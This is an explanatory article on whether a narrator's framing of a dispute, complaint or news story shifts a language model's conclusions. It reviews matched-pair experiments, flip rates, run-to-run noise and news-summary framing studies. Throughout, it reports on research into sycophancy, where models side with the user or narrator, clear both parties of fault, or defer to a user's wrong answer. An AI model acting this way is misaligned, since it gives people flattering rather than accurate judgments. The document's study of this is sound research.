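# How narrator framing in long documents steers model conclusions

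## What narrator framing is and how its effect is measured

Narrator framing is how the person telling a story or making a report shapes a reader's understanding of the facts through wording, emphasis, order and omission. Researchers have long studied its effect on human readers, and more recently they have begun to test whether it also affects large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these models to summarize, review or judge complaints, witness statements, scientific papers and news articles, which are usually written from a point of view. Researchers want to know whether, and how much, a model's conclusion changes with that point of view when the evidence stays the same.

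Take an invented workplace dispute between Owen, an analyst, and Marta, his manager. They agree on four facts. A client report was due on a Friday. On the Wednesday, Marta changed the list of data it had to cover. Owen delivered the report the following Monday. Marta then took over his calls with the client. Owen tells it like this:

> Two days before the Friday deadline, Marta rewrote the data list. I still finished the full report by Monday. She responded by cutting me out of my own client calls.

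And Marta like this:

> Owen's report was due on Friday, and the client had nothing until Monday. I had updated the data list on Wednesday. After the delay I took over his client calls myself.

Both accounts contain all four facts. But a model that has only Owen's account might conclude that Marta moved the target and then punished him for missing it. A model that has only Marta's might conclude that Owen missed a deadline and she stepped in to protect the client. Viewpoint adoption occurs when the model states either reading as its own conclusion. A summary such as "Owen believes that Marta punished him" reports his viewpoint without adopting it.

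### Narrator, author, user and the people described

The term "narrator" comes from the study of literature. Margolin (2012), in the entry *Narrator* in an online handbook of narratology, defines it as the highest-level speaking position in a text, the voice that gives the whole account and quotes any other speakers. The author, by contrast, is an actual person. Margolin allows for a narrator in any narrative text, fictional or not, so a complaint or a case report has one too. In such documents, the narrator is the person whose voice tells or frames the account.

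The narrator and author of a working document are usually the same person, but they can differ. If a solicitor drafts Owen's statement for him, the solicitor is the author and Owen is the narrator. The user is whoever gives the document to the model, who might be Owen or a personnel officer with no stake in the matter. Owen and Marta are both people described in Owen's account.

The user's identity matters because models are known to agree with their users at the cost of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. When Owen uploads his own complaint, a verdict in his favour could come from sycophancy or from the way he tells the story. When the personnel officer uploads it, the way he tells the story is the only obvious explanation.

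Margolin also lists three things a narrator can be unreliable about: the facts, their interpretation, and their evaluation. Narrator framing works mostly through interpretation and evaluation. Owen's facts are all correct, including the dates, but his phrase "her response was" supplies a motive for what Marta did, and "my own client calls" implies that she had no right to do it.

### Framing by equivalent wording and framing by emphasis

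Scholars use the word "framing" for two rather different things. One is equivalence framing, in which the same options are described in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group faced the same choice worded as deaths, where either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% chose the certain option. Subtraction turns one wording into the other, so the difference in wording is the natural explanation for the reversal.

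The other kind is emphasis framing. The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Owen presents the late change to the data list as the problem and Marta as its cause, while Marta presents the client's wait as the problem and Owen as its cause. Entman also holds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

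In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) applied this definition to machine-written news summaries. They count a summary as framed if it presents events through an identifiable interpretive lens, which can consist of selective emphasis or omission, evaluative wording, or the assignment of cause and responsibility. In one of their examples, a human-written summary states that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article, also compatible with the facts, describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

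Narrator framing is mostly of this kind, which makes its effect harder to measure. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, point out that studies of emphasis framing often change both what people are told and how they are told it. A change in opinion may then come from a stronger argument or an extra fact. The problem is worst when a narrator omits a fact. If Marta had left out the change to the data list, a model that blamed Owen would only be responding to the evidence it had. A fair test has to include the omitted fact elsewhere in the document, such as in an attached email, so that both versions contain the same evidence even though only one narrator draws attention to it.

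Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its readers. The same is true of language models, so measuring a frame's effect requires an experiment.

### How a model takes in a long document

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes them as a single sequence, up to a maximum length called the context window, which in current models can hold a long book. This sequence includes the user's request, the document, and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Special markers, which are also tokens, may separate these parts. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

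So the evidence, the narrator's tone and the question all affect the answer through the same computation. For example, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton gave four models prompts that contained the transcript of an argument, a question about who behaved worse, the possible answers, and then the word "Answer:", all in one piece of text.

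### Matched pairs, framing shift and flip rate

The basic experiment uses matched pairs, which are two versions of a document with the same evidence but different framing. The researcher asks the model the same question about each version and compares the answers.

To make each pair, Farzi and colleagues took a real argument between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and changed only one speaker's username, to "Me". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made larger changes. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a model retell each one from a different point of view. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them.

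Swapping a name changes almost nothing else in the text, but real narrators rarely differ by only one word. Full retellings are more realistic, but they can change other things along with the voice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings, for example, also dropped the forum's own vocabulary, which could account for part of any effect.

Two measures summarise the results. The framing shift is the model's score or answer rate on one version minus its score or rate on the other. In Farzi and colleagues' study, models picked the attacker as the worse-behaved party in 66.7% of cases when all speakers had their usernames, and in 58.5% when the attacker was "Me", a shift of −8.2 percentage points. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes between the two versions, and it can differ greatly from the size of the framing shift.

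Suppose a model judges 200 disputes between an employee and a manager. It reads each dispute once as the employee tells it and once as the manager tells it, and decides each time whether the manager was at fault.

| | Manager tells it: at fault | Manager tells it: not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee tells it: at fault** | 72 | 32 | 104 |
| **Employee tells it: not at fault** | 28 | 68 | 96 |
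| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The model blames the manager in 104 of 200 disputes (52%) when the employee is the narrator and in 100 (50%) when the manager is, a framing shift of 2 points. The verdict changes in 60 disputes, a flip rate of 30%. In 32 of these (16% of all disputes), the model blames the manager only when the employee narrates, and in the other 28 (14%), only when the manager narrates. In general, if a share *a* of cases flips one way and a share *b* flips the other way, the framing shift is *a* − *b* and the flip rate is *a* + *b*, so the framing shift can be small even when many verdicts change.

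Something like this happened with real data in Farzi and colleagues' study, where the shift was 8.2 points. Of the judgments that had matched the attacker under the neutral version, 26.8% stopped doing so once the attacker became "Me". Together the two figures imply that very roughly 18 cases in 100 moved away from the attacker and 10 in 100 moved towards. The shift is the more useful figure for an organisation that wants to know whether its model favours complainants overall, but Owen, who has only one complaint, has more reason to care about the flip rate.

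It helps to count flips in each direction separately. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of how typing errors and similar noise affect models that judge text, does this and tests whether flips one way outnumber flips the other way by more than chance would allow. In the invented example they do not, because 60 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 32 to 28 about 70% of the time. The paper also stresses that a flip rate measures stability, not correctness. If the verdict changes while the evidence stays the same, something other than the evidence changed it, but the flip doesn't show which verdict was right.

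The number of possible verdicts also affects the measurement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models five, including "all at fault" and "no one at fault", and 42% of the flips did not change whether the narrator was blamed.

### Why one run is not enough

Chance alone could produce a flip rate of 30%. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same input can give different verdicts on different runs. Suppose the model in the example always gives the same verdict on 80 of the disputes (42 "at fault", 38 "not at fault") and is equally likely to give either verdict on the other 120, whoever tells the story. One run on each version would then fill the four cells of the table, on average, with 72, 30, 30 and 68. These numbers almost exactly match the table above, even though framing has no effect on this model.

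Running each version several times can distinguish the two situations. If the verdict is effectively a coin toss, ten runs on each version will give around five "at fault" verdicts under either narrator, whereas if framing decides it, they might give nine under the employee and one under the manager. It is therefore useful to compare the flip rate across versions with how often the verdict changes between runs of a single version.

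How often a model disagrees with itself on repeated runs varies a great deal. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts still flipped, depending on the model and the test. For the main judge, the rate was about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari recommends at least five re-runs.

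Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more noise in two small OpenAI models at their default temperature. Over 50 runs on each of 29 questions, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run result with 95% probability. The 13.6% is probably towards the high end, since Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs. It also has to be converted before it can be compared with a flip rate between versions, because on a yes-or-no question where 14% of runs go against the majority, two single runs disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

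Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did measure this noise floor, and found that their four models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts. Small edits, such as changing a location or dropping a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the post from another point of view flipped 24.3%, and for every model the figure was at least twice its own noise floor. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large, although the study ran each altered post only once per model. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those in use in late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

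### The same effect in people

Human readers lean towards the side they hear from, even when they know they are hearing only one side. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) describes something close to a matched-pair test on students. Everyone read the background to a set of legal disputes. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments and others only the defendant's, and neither side's arguments contained any new facts. The students then predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, would find for the plaintiff.

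Participants who had read the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 on average, and those who had read the defendant's predicted 9.5. These participants were more confident than people who had read both sides, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them that the jurors knew more than they did. The bias was largest where the jurors were evenly split, and it shrank greatly when participants had to rate the strength of the other side's case.

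One explanation draws on naive realism. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes this as the conviction that one sees the world as it is, so people who see it differently must be biased. Farzi and colleagues extend this idea and the related idea of myside bias (weighing evidence in favour of one's own side) from a person's own view to a narrator's. In their account, people adopt the narrator's interpretation of events and then treat it as neutral. The legal experiment is the better comparison for a language model because the students in it had no side of their own.

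### Four views of what models do

Researchers disagree about what happens when a model reads a slanted account. One view is that models reach conclusions that favor the narrator, as Farzi and colleagues conclude from the Wikipedia arguments. Another is that models replace the narrator's frame with their own, which would fit Pastorino and Moosavi's finding that several large models frame the news more often than human summary writers do. A simpler view is that the shifts come from where a passage appears in the input (position bias) and how familiar its wording is, including a model's preference for text it wrote (self-preference). A fourth is that deferring to an author is often correct, because the author usually knows things about the case that the document does not show.

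## The view that models side with whoever tells the story

On this view, a model judging a dispute favours a person more when that person narrates it. Given the same facts, it should blame Marta more often when it reads Owen's account, and vice versa. The best controlled evidence is Farzi and colleagues' experiment with arguments between Wikipedia editors, because the versions of each argument differ only in the speakers' labels.

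### Arguments with one speaker renamed "Me"

The arguments come from Conversations Gone Awry, a public collection in which crowd workers marked the personal attacks. Farzi and colleagues kept only conversations with a single attack, always in the last turn, so each has one known attacker. The conversations have two to nine speakers, three on average, and a random guess would identify the attacker 36.1% of the time.

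Each speaker was labelled "Me" in one version of the conversation, both in the transcript and in the list of possible answers, and in a neutral version everyone kept their username. The researchers ran every version twice, once in full and once without the final turn, which contained the attack. They asked the models whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made it, and whose behaviour was more problematic. Three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered each prompt ten times, and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini answered each prompt once.

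The table gives the results for all four models together when the attacker has a username and when the attacker is "Me".

| Answer | Attack shown | Attack removed |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's behaviour was more problematic | 66.7% → 58.5% (−8.2 points) | 48.2% → 38.3% (−9.9) |
| The attacker made the attack | 78.5% → 72.0% (−6.5) | 46.3% → 40.0% (−6.3) |
| There was an attack | 75.8% → 75.0% (−0.8) | 29.7% → 29.9% (+0.2) |

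The models noticed the attack about equally often whoever was labeled "Me", but the label changed whom they held responsible. Even in cases where a model had separately reported the attack, it blamed the attacker 67.7% of the time when the attacker appeared under a username and 57.7% when the attacker was labeled "Me".

Farzi and colleagues found that relabelling the attacker as "Me" eliminated 26.8% of the verdicts against the attacker when the attack was shown, and 40.6% when it was removed. The models do lean towards the narrator, but the 40.6% overstates how far, because part of the change is ordinary instability. With the attack removed, relabelling also changed 17.1% of the "yes" answers about whether there was an attack to "no", yet the overall share of "yes" answers barely moved, so about as many answers must have changed from "no" to "yes". For blame in the same condition, the published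 figures imply that very roughly 20 cases in 100 moved away from the attacker and 10 moved towards the attacker.

The lean also varies a great deal between models. These are the framing shifts in blame for each one:

| Model | Attack shown | Attack removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 | −21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −18.2 | −17.6 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.1 | −6.9 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | −2.1 | −1.0 |

Llama and Qwen produce most of the pooled effect. The shifts for gpt-4.1-mini are about as large as the margins of error on its scores, so it may have no lean.

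Blame is also a matter of opinion. The collection has no label for whose behaviour was worse, so Farzi and colleagues counted the attacker as the one who behaved worse, although someone who provokes an attack may deserve more blame. The question of who made the attack has a right answer, and the evidence that models side with the narrator is weaker on that question. With the attack shown, Llama's accuracy fell by 24.1 points when the attacker was "Me" and Qwen's by 5.0, while gpt-4.1-mini and Mistral became slightly more accurate.

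### Why a blameless narrator seems to improve the verdicts

When "Me" is a speaker other than the attacker, the models blame the attacker more often than in the neutral version (70.5% against 66.7% with the attack shown, and 54.8% against 48.2% with it removed). Most of this increase comes from elimination rather than from better judgment. In an argument between two people, a model that avoids blaming "Me" has only the attacker left to choose.

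A model that never picks "Me" as the attacker can score higher without being any better at reading the argument. Suppose a model picks the attacker 70% of the time when everyone has a username and spreads the other 30% evenly over the remaining speakers. If one of those remaining speakers is renamed "Me" and the model never picks "Me", its score rises from 70% to 100% when there are two speakers. With six speakers, avoiding "Me" removes only 6 of the 30 points of error, and the score rises to about 74% (70 out of 94).

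The real results follow this pattern. When models were asked who made the attack and the attack was shown, the gain was 13.1 points in conversations between two people and −0.7 in conversations between six. With the attack removed, it fell from 16.2 points to 1.1. So the gain is more evidence that some models avoid blaming "Me", and very little evidence that they reason better from an innocent person's viewpoint. A test made up mostly of two-person disputes, like Owen and Marta's, will also make a model that protects narrators look more accurate whenever the narrator is in the right.

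### First-person and third-person accounts

Other researchers have gone further than relabelling a speaker and compared whole accounts in the first and third person. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short prompts about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. They wrote half in the first person and half in the third, and gave them all to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. They looked for what they call narrative alignment, in which the model turns the narrator's tentative reading into a firmer one. This is close to viewpoint adoption. It occurred in 13 of 36 responses to first-person prompts and 7 of 36 responses to third-person prompts. The model did the reverse, replacing the narrator's reading with a different and equally confident one, in 3 first-person and 6 third-person cases.

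The direction of the difference fits the view, but the numbers are small. A gap like 13 to 7 would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. One author coded all the responses, and the prompts are not true matched pairs. For instance, one first-person prompt is about "my supervisor", while a comparable third-person prompt begins "A student says their teacher has become unusually distant". The people involved are different, and "says" marks the account as someone's claim. The models also rarely left the question open, whoever was speaking, and by the researchers' count only 9 of the 72 responses preserved the uncertainty.

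A much larger experiment points the other way. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. They showed eight models, including GPT-5.5, 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful reply and one unsuccessful one. In one condition, the model played the author of the post and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the other, it predicted, as an observer, whether the author had been persuaded.

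All eight models were easier to persuade when playing the author than when observing, the opposite of what we would expect if speaking in the narrator's voice made a model loyal to the narrator. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted a reply that had failed to persuade the real author in 37.6% of all its judgments as the author, compared with 8.6% as an observer. Chen and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, because the model playing the author receives the challenger's argument directly, in the user's turn, and gives way to it. That would mean models favour whoever is addressing them, which is often the narrator but here was the narrator's opponent. However, conceding a point and predicting whether a stranger will concede it are different tasks, and the observing models may have answered "no" because it is a safe guess about strangers.

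Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, also found little sign that models favor narrators. They chose 131 first-person disputes on which human readers had split evenly, and had four models rate who was more to blame, from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). GPT-4o's average was 2.86, which puts slightly more blame on the narrator than the 3 that would match the human split. The researchers then assigned the models 500 personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. The persona changed how much blame the narrator received, with authoritarian-right personas the harshest, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, unlike Qwen3, leaned towards blaming the narrator throughout.

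This counts against the idea that models go easy on every narrator. It doesn't rule out a framing shift, because each dispute had only one narrator. A model could judge everyone more strictly than people do and still be stricter with Marta when Owen tells the story than when she does.

### One dispute told from both sides

The same problem affects the best-known work on sycophancy in personal advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's self-image too much, which a model can do by agreeing, softening criticism or accepting the user's assumptions. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, uses posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the top-ranked comment blamed the poster, eight models cleared the poster 42% of the time on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. On other requests for advice, the models accepted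 the user's framing in 90% of responses, compared with 60% for human advisers.

These figures suggest that models are lenient, but they can't show that the narrator's position is the cause, because a model that cleared everyone of blame would get the same score. Some of the measures also count considerate wording as sycophancy. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a model rewrite the forum's top comments to acknowledge the poster's side more considerately. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored as clearly more sycophantic. The top comment is also a somewhat unreliable standard. In a sample of posts where both the top comment and a model had blamed the poster, human participants sided with the poster 27% of the time.

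Testing models on both sides' accounts of a dispute avoids most of these problems. A later version of ELEPHANT pairs each post with a rewrite from the other party's perspective. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, the models told both narrators they were not at fault in 48% of conflicts. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) applies the same test to 1,591 pairs with four assistant personas. The ordinary assistant cleared both narrators in 24.64% of pairs, one with an objective persona in 19.42%, and one with a strongly sycophantic persona in 62.73%.

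*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation because the two verdicts contradict each other. But they contradict each other only if someone has to be at fault. A model can clear both people without inconsistency if its assessment is that neither behaved badly.

The share of disputes in which a model clears both narrators is hard to interpret without the share in which it blames both. Suppose exactly one party is at fault in every dispute. A model that clears both narrators has changed its verdict in favour of whoever is speaking, and a model that blames both has changed it against whoever is speaking. If it does the first in a share *c* of disputes and the second in a share *d*, the framing shift towards the narrator is *c* − *d*. A model that clears both in 25% of disputes and blames both in another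 25% is unstable but has no lean, while one that clears both in 25% and never blames both leans towards the narrator by 25 points.

Even so, retellings from both sides resemble real documents more closely than a change of label does. Owen and Marta stress different facts, and changing a label to "Me" doesn't reproduce that difference. But if the model's conclusion shifts between the retellings, the cause could be the slant, the use of the first person, or the user's change of sides.

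### Preference training and next-word prediction

The first of two main explanations for why a model would lean towards a narrator is preference training. Developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so if people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Cheng and colleagues checked some of the preference data used for this kind of training and found that it rewards socially sycophantic answers. On this explanation, a model protects "Me" because "me" in a chat normally refers to the user, whom it has learned to please.

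The second explanation is next-word prediction. Before any preference training, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, where what follows an account usually keeps the same voice and assumptions. Patel and Pavlick tested an early form of this in 2021 by giving GPT-2 and similar models prompts whose wording hinted at the writer's attitude, for example by using "claimed" instead of "said" to cast doubt on a statement. The change measurably affected the style and topics of the text the models produced. These models had no preference training, so the effect did not come from a learned tendency to please.

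Training text may also teach models to side with narrators. Farzi and colleagues point out that in a large collection of posts from the same Reddit forum, readers blamed the narrator less often than the other people involved. A model trained on text like that could learn to associate "I" with being in the right.

An early experiment seemed to favour prediction. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes how Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user followed by a political question, and the models tended to give the answer that such a user would like. This tendency was stronger in larger models but did not increase with further reinforcement learning. The survey suggests that sycophancy may therefore be a sophisticated kind of imitation. The experiment dates from 2022, though, and training methods have changed a lot since.

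In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions, preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. It made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. But the models followed the wrong opinion more often when it belonged to "I" than when it belonged to "they", by 13.6% on average.

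A language model computes its answer through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues estimated which answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. The early layers looked much the same with and without the user's opinion. The two runs diverged from about layer 16, and by about layer 19 the wrong answer was ahead in the run with the opinion. First-person and third-person opinions had similar effects on the model's internal state until about layer 24, after which the first-person version changed it more.

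The researchers then copied the internal state from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and agreement with the user fell by 36%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they made the swap at layer 32, the last one, where replacing the internal state comes close to replacing the answer. The layer-by-layer results are more useful, and suggest that "I" and "they" lead to different processing late in the computation, in the same Llama model that protected the narrator most in the Wikipedia experiment.

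Three of the seven models, OPT, Falcon and Pythia, are next-word predictors without preference training, and they also followed answers attributed to "I" more than answers attributed to "they". Preference training therefore can't be the whole explanation. But models of that age and size do little better than guessing on exam questions, so they may have just repeated the letter in the prompt.

If preference training causes the lean, it should follow the user and be much weaker in a model that has not yet had that training. If prediction causes it, the lean should follow the document's voice, whoever uploads the document, and already be present before preference training. Running the Wikipedia test on a model before and after preference training would be a fairly easy way to compare the two explanations.

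### Whether "Me" is the narrator or the user

The bias that Farzi and colleagues attribute to narrators in the Wikipedia experiment could instead be sycophancy towards the user. The prompts begin "Here is a conversation:" and never explain who is asking. If a transcript labels one speaker "Me", the natural reading is that "Me" is the user who pasted it in. The comparison of "I believe" with "they believe" has the same flaw, since "I" is the user there and "they" is someone else.

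Few tests involve a narrator who clearly isn't the user. Some use medical abstracts that present weak results favorably, where the narrators are researchers the user has probably never met, and others use fiction. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) reports a pilot in which six models solved detective puzzles. In one story, the first-person narrator was involved in the crime, according to the puzzle's author. None of the models selected the narrator in any of 30 runs. In some runs the models mentioned the narrator's part in events, and in one the model excused it by describing the narrator as an "innocent tool being exploited". This looks like siding with the narrator, but the pilot had no third-person version of the story for comparison, and the models may just have had a narrower idea of what counts as involvement.

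### Newer models

The models in the Wikipedia experiment were small, and well behind the systems people use in late 2026. Isley and colleagues provide the best test of newer ones. They took forum posts in which the top comment had blamed the poster, made a neutral third-person version of each, and compared the verdicts. A case scores 1 if the model finds more fault with the poster in the third-person version, 0 if it finds less, and ½ if there is no difference. If a share *a* of cases scores 1 and a share *b* scores 0, the average is

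½ + (*a* − *b*) / 2

so a score of 0.5 means no overall lean. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56, which means that 12% more of its verdicts were kinder to the first-person poster than were harsher. Claude's 0.47 is a lean of 6 points in the opposite direction.

This is strong evidence against the simple form of the view. The poster is both narrator and user in the first-person version and neither in the third-person version, so a lean towards the narrator or the user should have raised the score. The posts also left the models plenty of room to be lenient. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, an audit of ELEPHANT's two-sided test, Wang likewise found less siding with narrators in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

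However, the result has two limits. The score, like a framing shift, can hide flips in both directions. The third-person versions also start from the poster's own account, so they change who is speaking but keep the poster's choice of what to include and leave out. If Owen's complaint misleads a model through what it emphasises, it could mislead the model just as much in the third person, and this test would not detect it. This is also a reason to be cautious about third-person rewriting as a remedy.

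Instructions can easily bring back a model's lean toward the narrator. When Isley and colleagues told models to respond more receptively, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Many companies tell their assistants to be warm and supportive, so a model that is even-handed in a test may be less so in a product. Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of those conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. In most of the relationship conversations, the user is the narrator and the other person is absent. The study did not compare different narrators, so it can't show how much of the 25% is due to the way users told their stories.

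### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers would have to vary the narrator and the user independently to find out which one a model is siding with. *Syco-bench* and *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) both vary the user's interest in the outcome, but neither changes the narrator while keeping the user the same. *Syco-bench* measures how far a model sides with its user over a friend in an argument, and whether it rates an idea more highly when the idea is presented as the user's. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* uses bets on factual questions, which have a correct answer. The bets are either between the user and a friend or between two of the user's friends, in which case the user has no stake.

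The full experiment on the dispute between Owen and Marta would use two documents, his account and hers, both containing the four agreed facts. Three users would submit each document to the model: Owen, Marta and a personnel officer with no stake in the matter. A sentence in the request would identify the user, for example "I'm Marta, and this is the complaint Owen made about me." The table shows invented results for how often a model blames Marta.

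| User | Owen's account | Marta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | 64% | 56% |
| Personnel officer | 58% | 50% |
| Marta | 52% | 44% |

Here, changing the narrator moves the result by 8 points whoever the user is, and this is the only effect that matters for the personnel officer. Changing the user from Marta to Owen moves the result by 12 points whichever account the model reads. Most existing two-sided tests cover only two of the six cells, Owen with his own account (64%) and Marta with hers (44%), so they would show a 20-point difference without separating the narrator's effect from the user's.

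The Wikipedia test needs a smaller change. The prompt could state that the user took no part in the conversation and that "Me" is the editor who saved the transcript. If the models still avoided blaming "Me", it would be much less likely that they did so because they took "Me" to be the user. Another version could replace the attacker's username with an ordinary first name, to test whether any short, familiar label has the same effect. Each version would need several runs. Some of the questions should have answers that the document settles, such as who changed the data list, so that a shift in the models' answers could count as an error.

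## The view that models replace the narrator's frame with their own

On this view, a model's summary often has a slant that the source did not have. A model might summarize both Owen's complaint and Marta's reply as the story of a manager protecting a client, because it tends to tell such stories that way. This is close to the opposite of siding with the narrator, since it would make little difference who the narrator was.

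A summary inherits a slant if it keeps the one in the source, and neutralises it if it drops it. It imposes a slant if it adds one to a neutral source or reverses the one that was there. For the dispute between Owen and Marta, the possibilities are:

| Source | Summary favours Owen | Summary favours neither | Summary favours Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owen's account** | inherits | neutralises | imposes |
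| **Neutral account** | imposes | stays neutral | imposes |
| **Marta's account** | imposes | neutralises | inherits |

Only the cells marked "imposes" fully support the view. A model that neutralises also discards the narrator's frame, but does not replace it with another slant.

### News summaries

To measure how often models frame the news, Pastorino and Moosavi took 15,499 summaries of BBC News articles by 27 systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. Three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not framed, and the majority label was used. An expert in framing analysis then labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when in doubt. Agreement between the expert's labels and the majority labels was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

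The researchers used the expert's labels to correct the jury's. The expert found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had called framed, and in 16.3% of those it had called not framed. Each summary therefore counts as either 0.778 or 0.163. If the jury calls a share *r* of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

0.163 + 0.615 *r*

The corrected rate for human-written summaries, which served as the baseline, was highest for political news, at about 53%, and lowest for health and science, at 31%. GPT-4, Claude and other large models often exceeded these rates. Nearly all did so for political news, and many did even for health and science, where readers usually expect neutral reporting. Smaller models often fell below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

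Within a family of models, the larger ones framed slightly less, so size does not seem to be the main cause. Training may matter more, since models trained further on this collection of BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 points lower than the same models without that training.

The comparison with human writers is less reliable than the comparison between models. All 320 summaries that the expert labelled came from models, so nobody checked whether the jury makes the same mistakes on human writing. Length may also affect the results, because a longer summary has more room for an evaluative phrase. The texts labelled as framed averaged 147 words, compared with 83 for the others. But the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19), so length is unlikely to explain the results fully.

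A more serious problem for the view is that the study labelled the summaries but not the articles, so it can't show which frames the models added. Suppose 60 of 100 articles are framed. One model keeps the frame in all 60 and adds none to the other 40. Another drops the frame from 30 of the 60 and adds one to 30 of the neutral articles. Both produce 60 framed summaries, but the first model added none of those frames and the second added half. Likewise, in the South African meat example, the model wrote of "a growing scandal" and the human summary did not, but the article may have used the word "scandal" or quoted someone who did.

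The direction of the slant is more informative than the number of slanted summaries, because careless rewording would push summaries in both directions, while we would expect a model with its own frame to push them consistently in one. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025) examined models' summaries of 20,344 American news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, and found that several well-known models leaned consistently towards the Democratic side. That lean could also come from the articles, so it counts as the models' own only to the extent that the summaries lean further than their sources.

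### Changes of sentiment in interviews and product reviews

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often summaries changed the framing of their sources, which were broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN and Amazon reviews of electronics. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed. This happened in 26.42% of cases, averaged over all the models tested.

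The rate for interviews ranged from about 22% for two Llama models to 41.9% for Gemma-3-27B and 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, the two newest models in the study. For reviews, these two models changed the sentiment in about 27% of cases, compared with about 15% for the Llama models.

An earlier draft of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of the changes for four of the models. The table shows their lowest and highest figures as a share of all summaries.

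| Change from source to summary | Interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 8.9–13.1% | 2.8–6.9% |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9–2.4% | 6.2–21.2% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.3–8.6% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.0–2.9% | 1.6–2.6% |
| Negative to positive | 0.1–0.7% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Positive to negative | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–1.8% |

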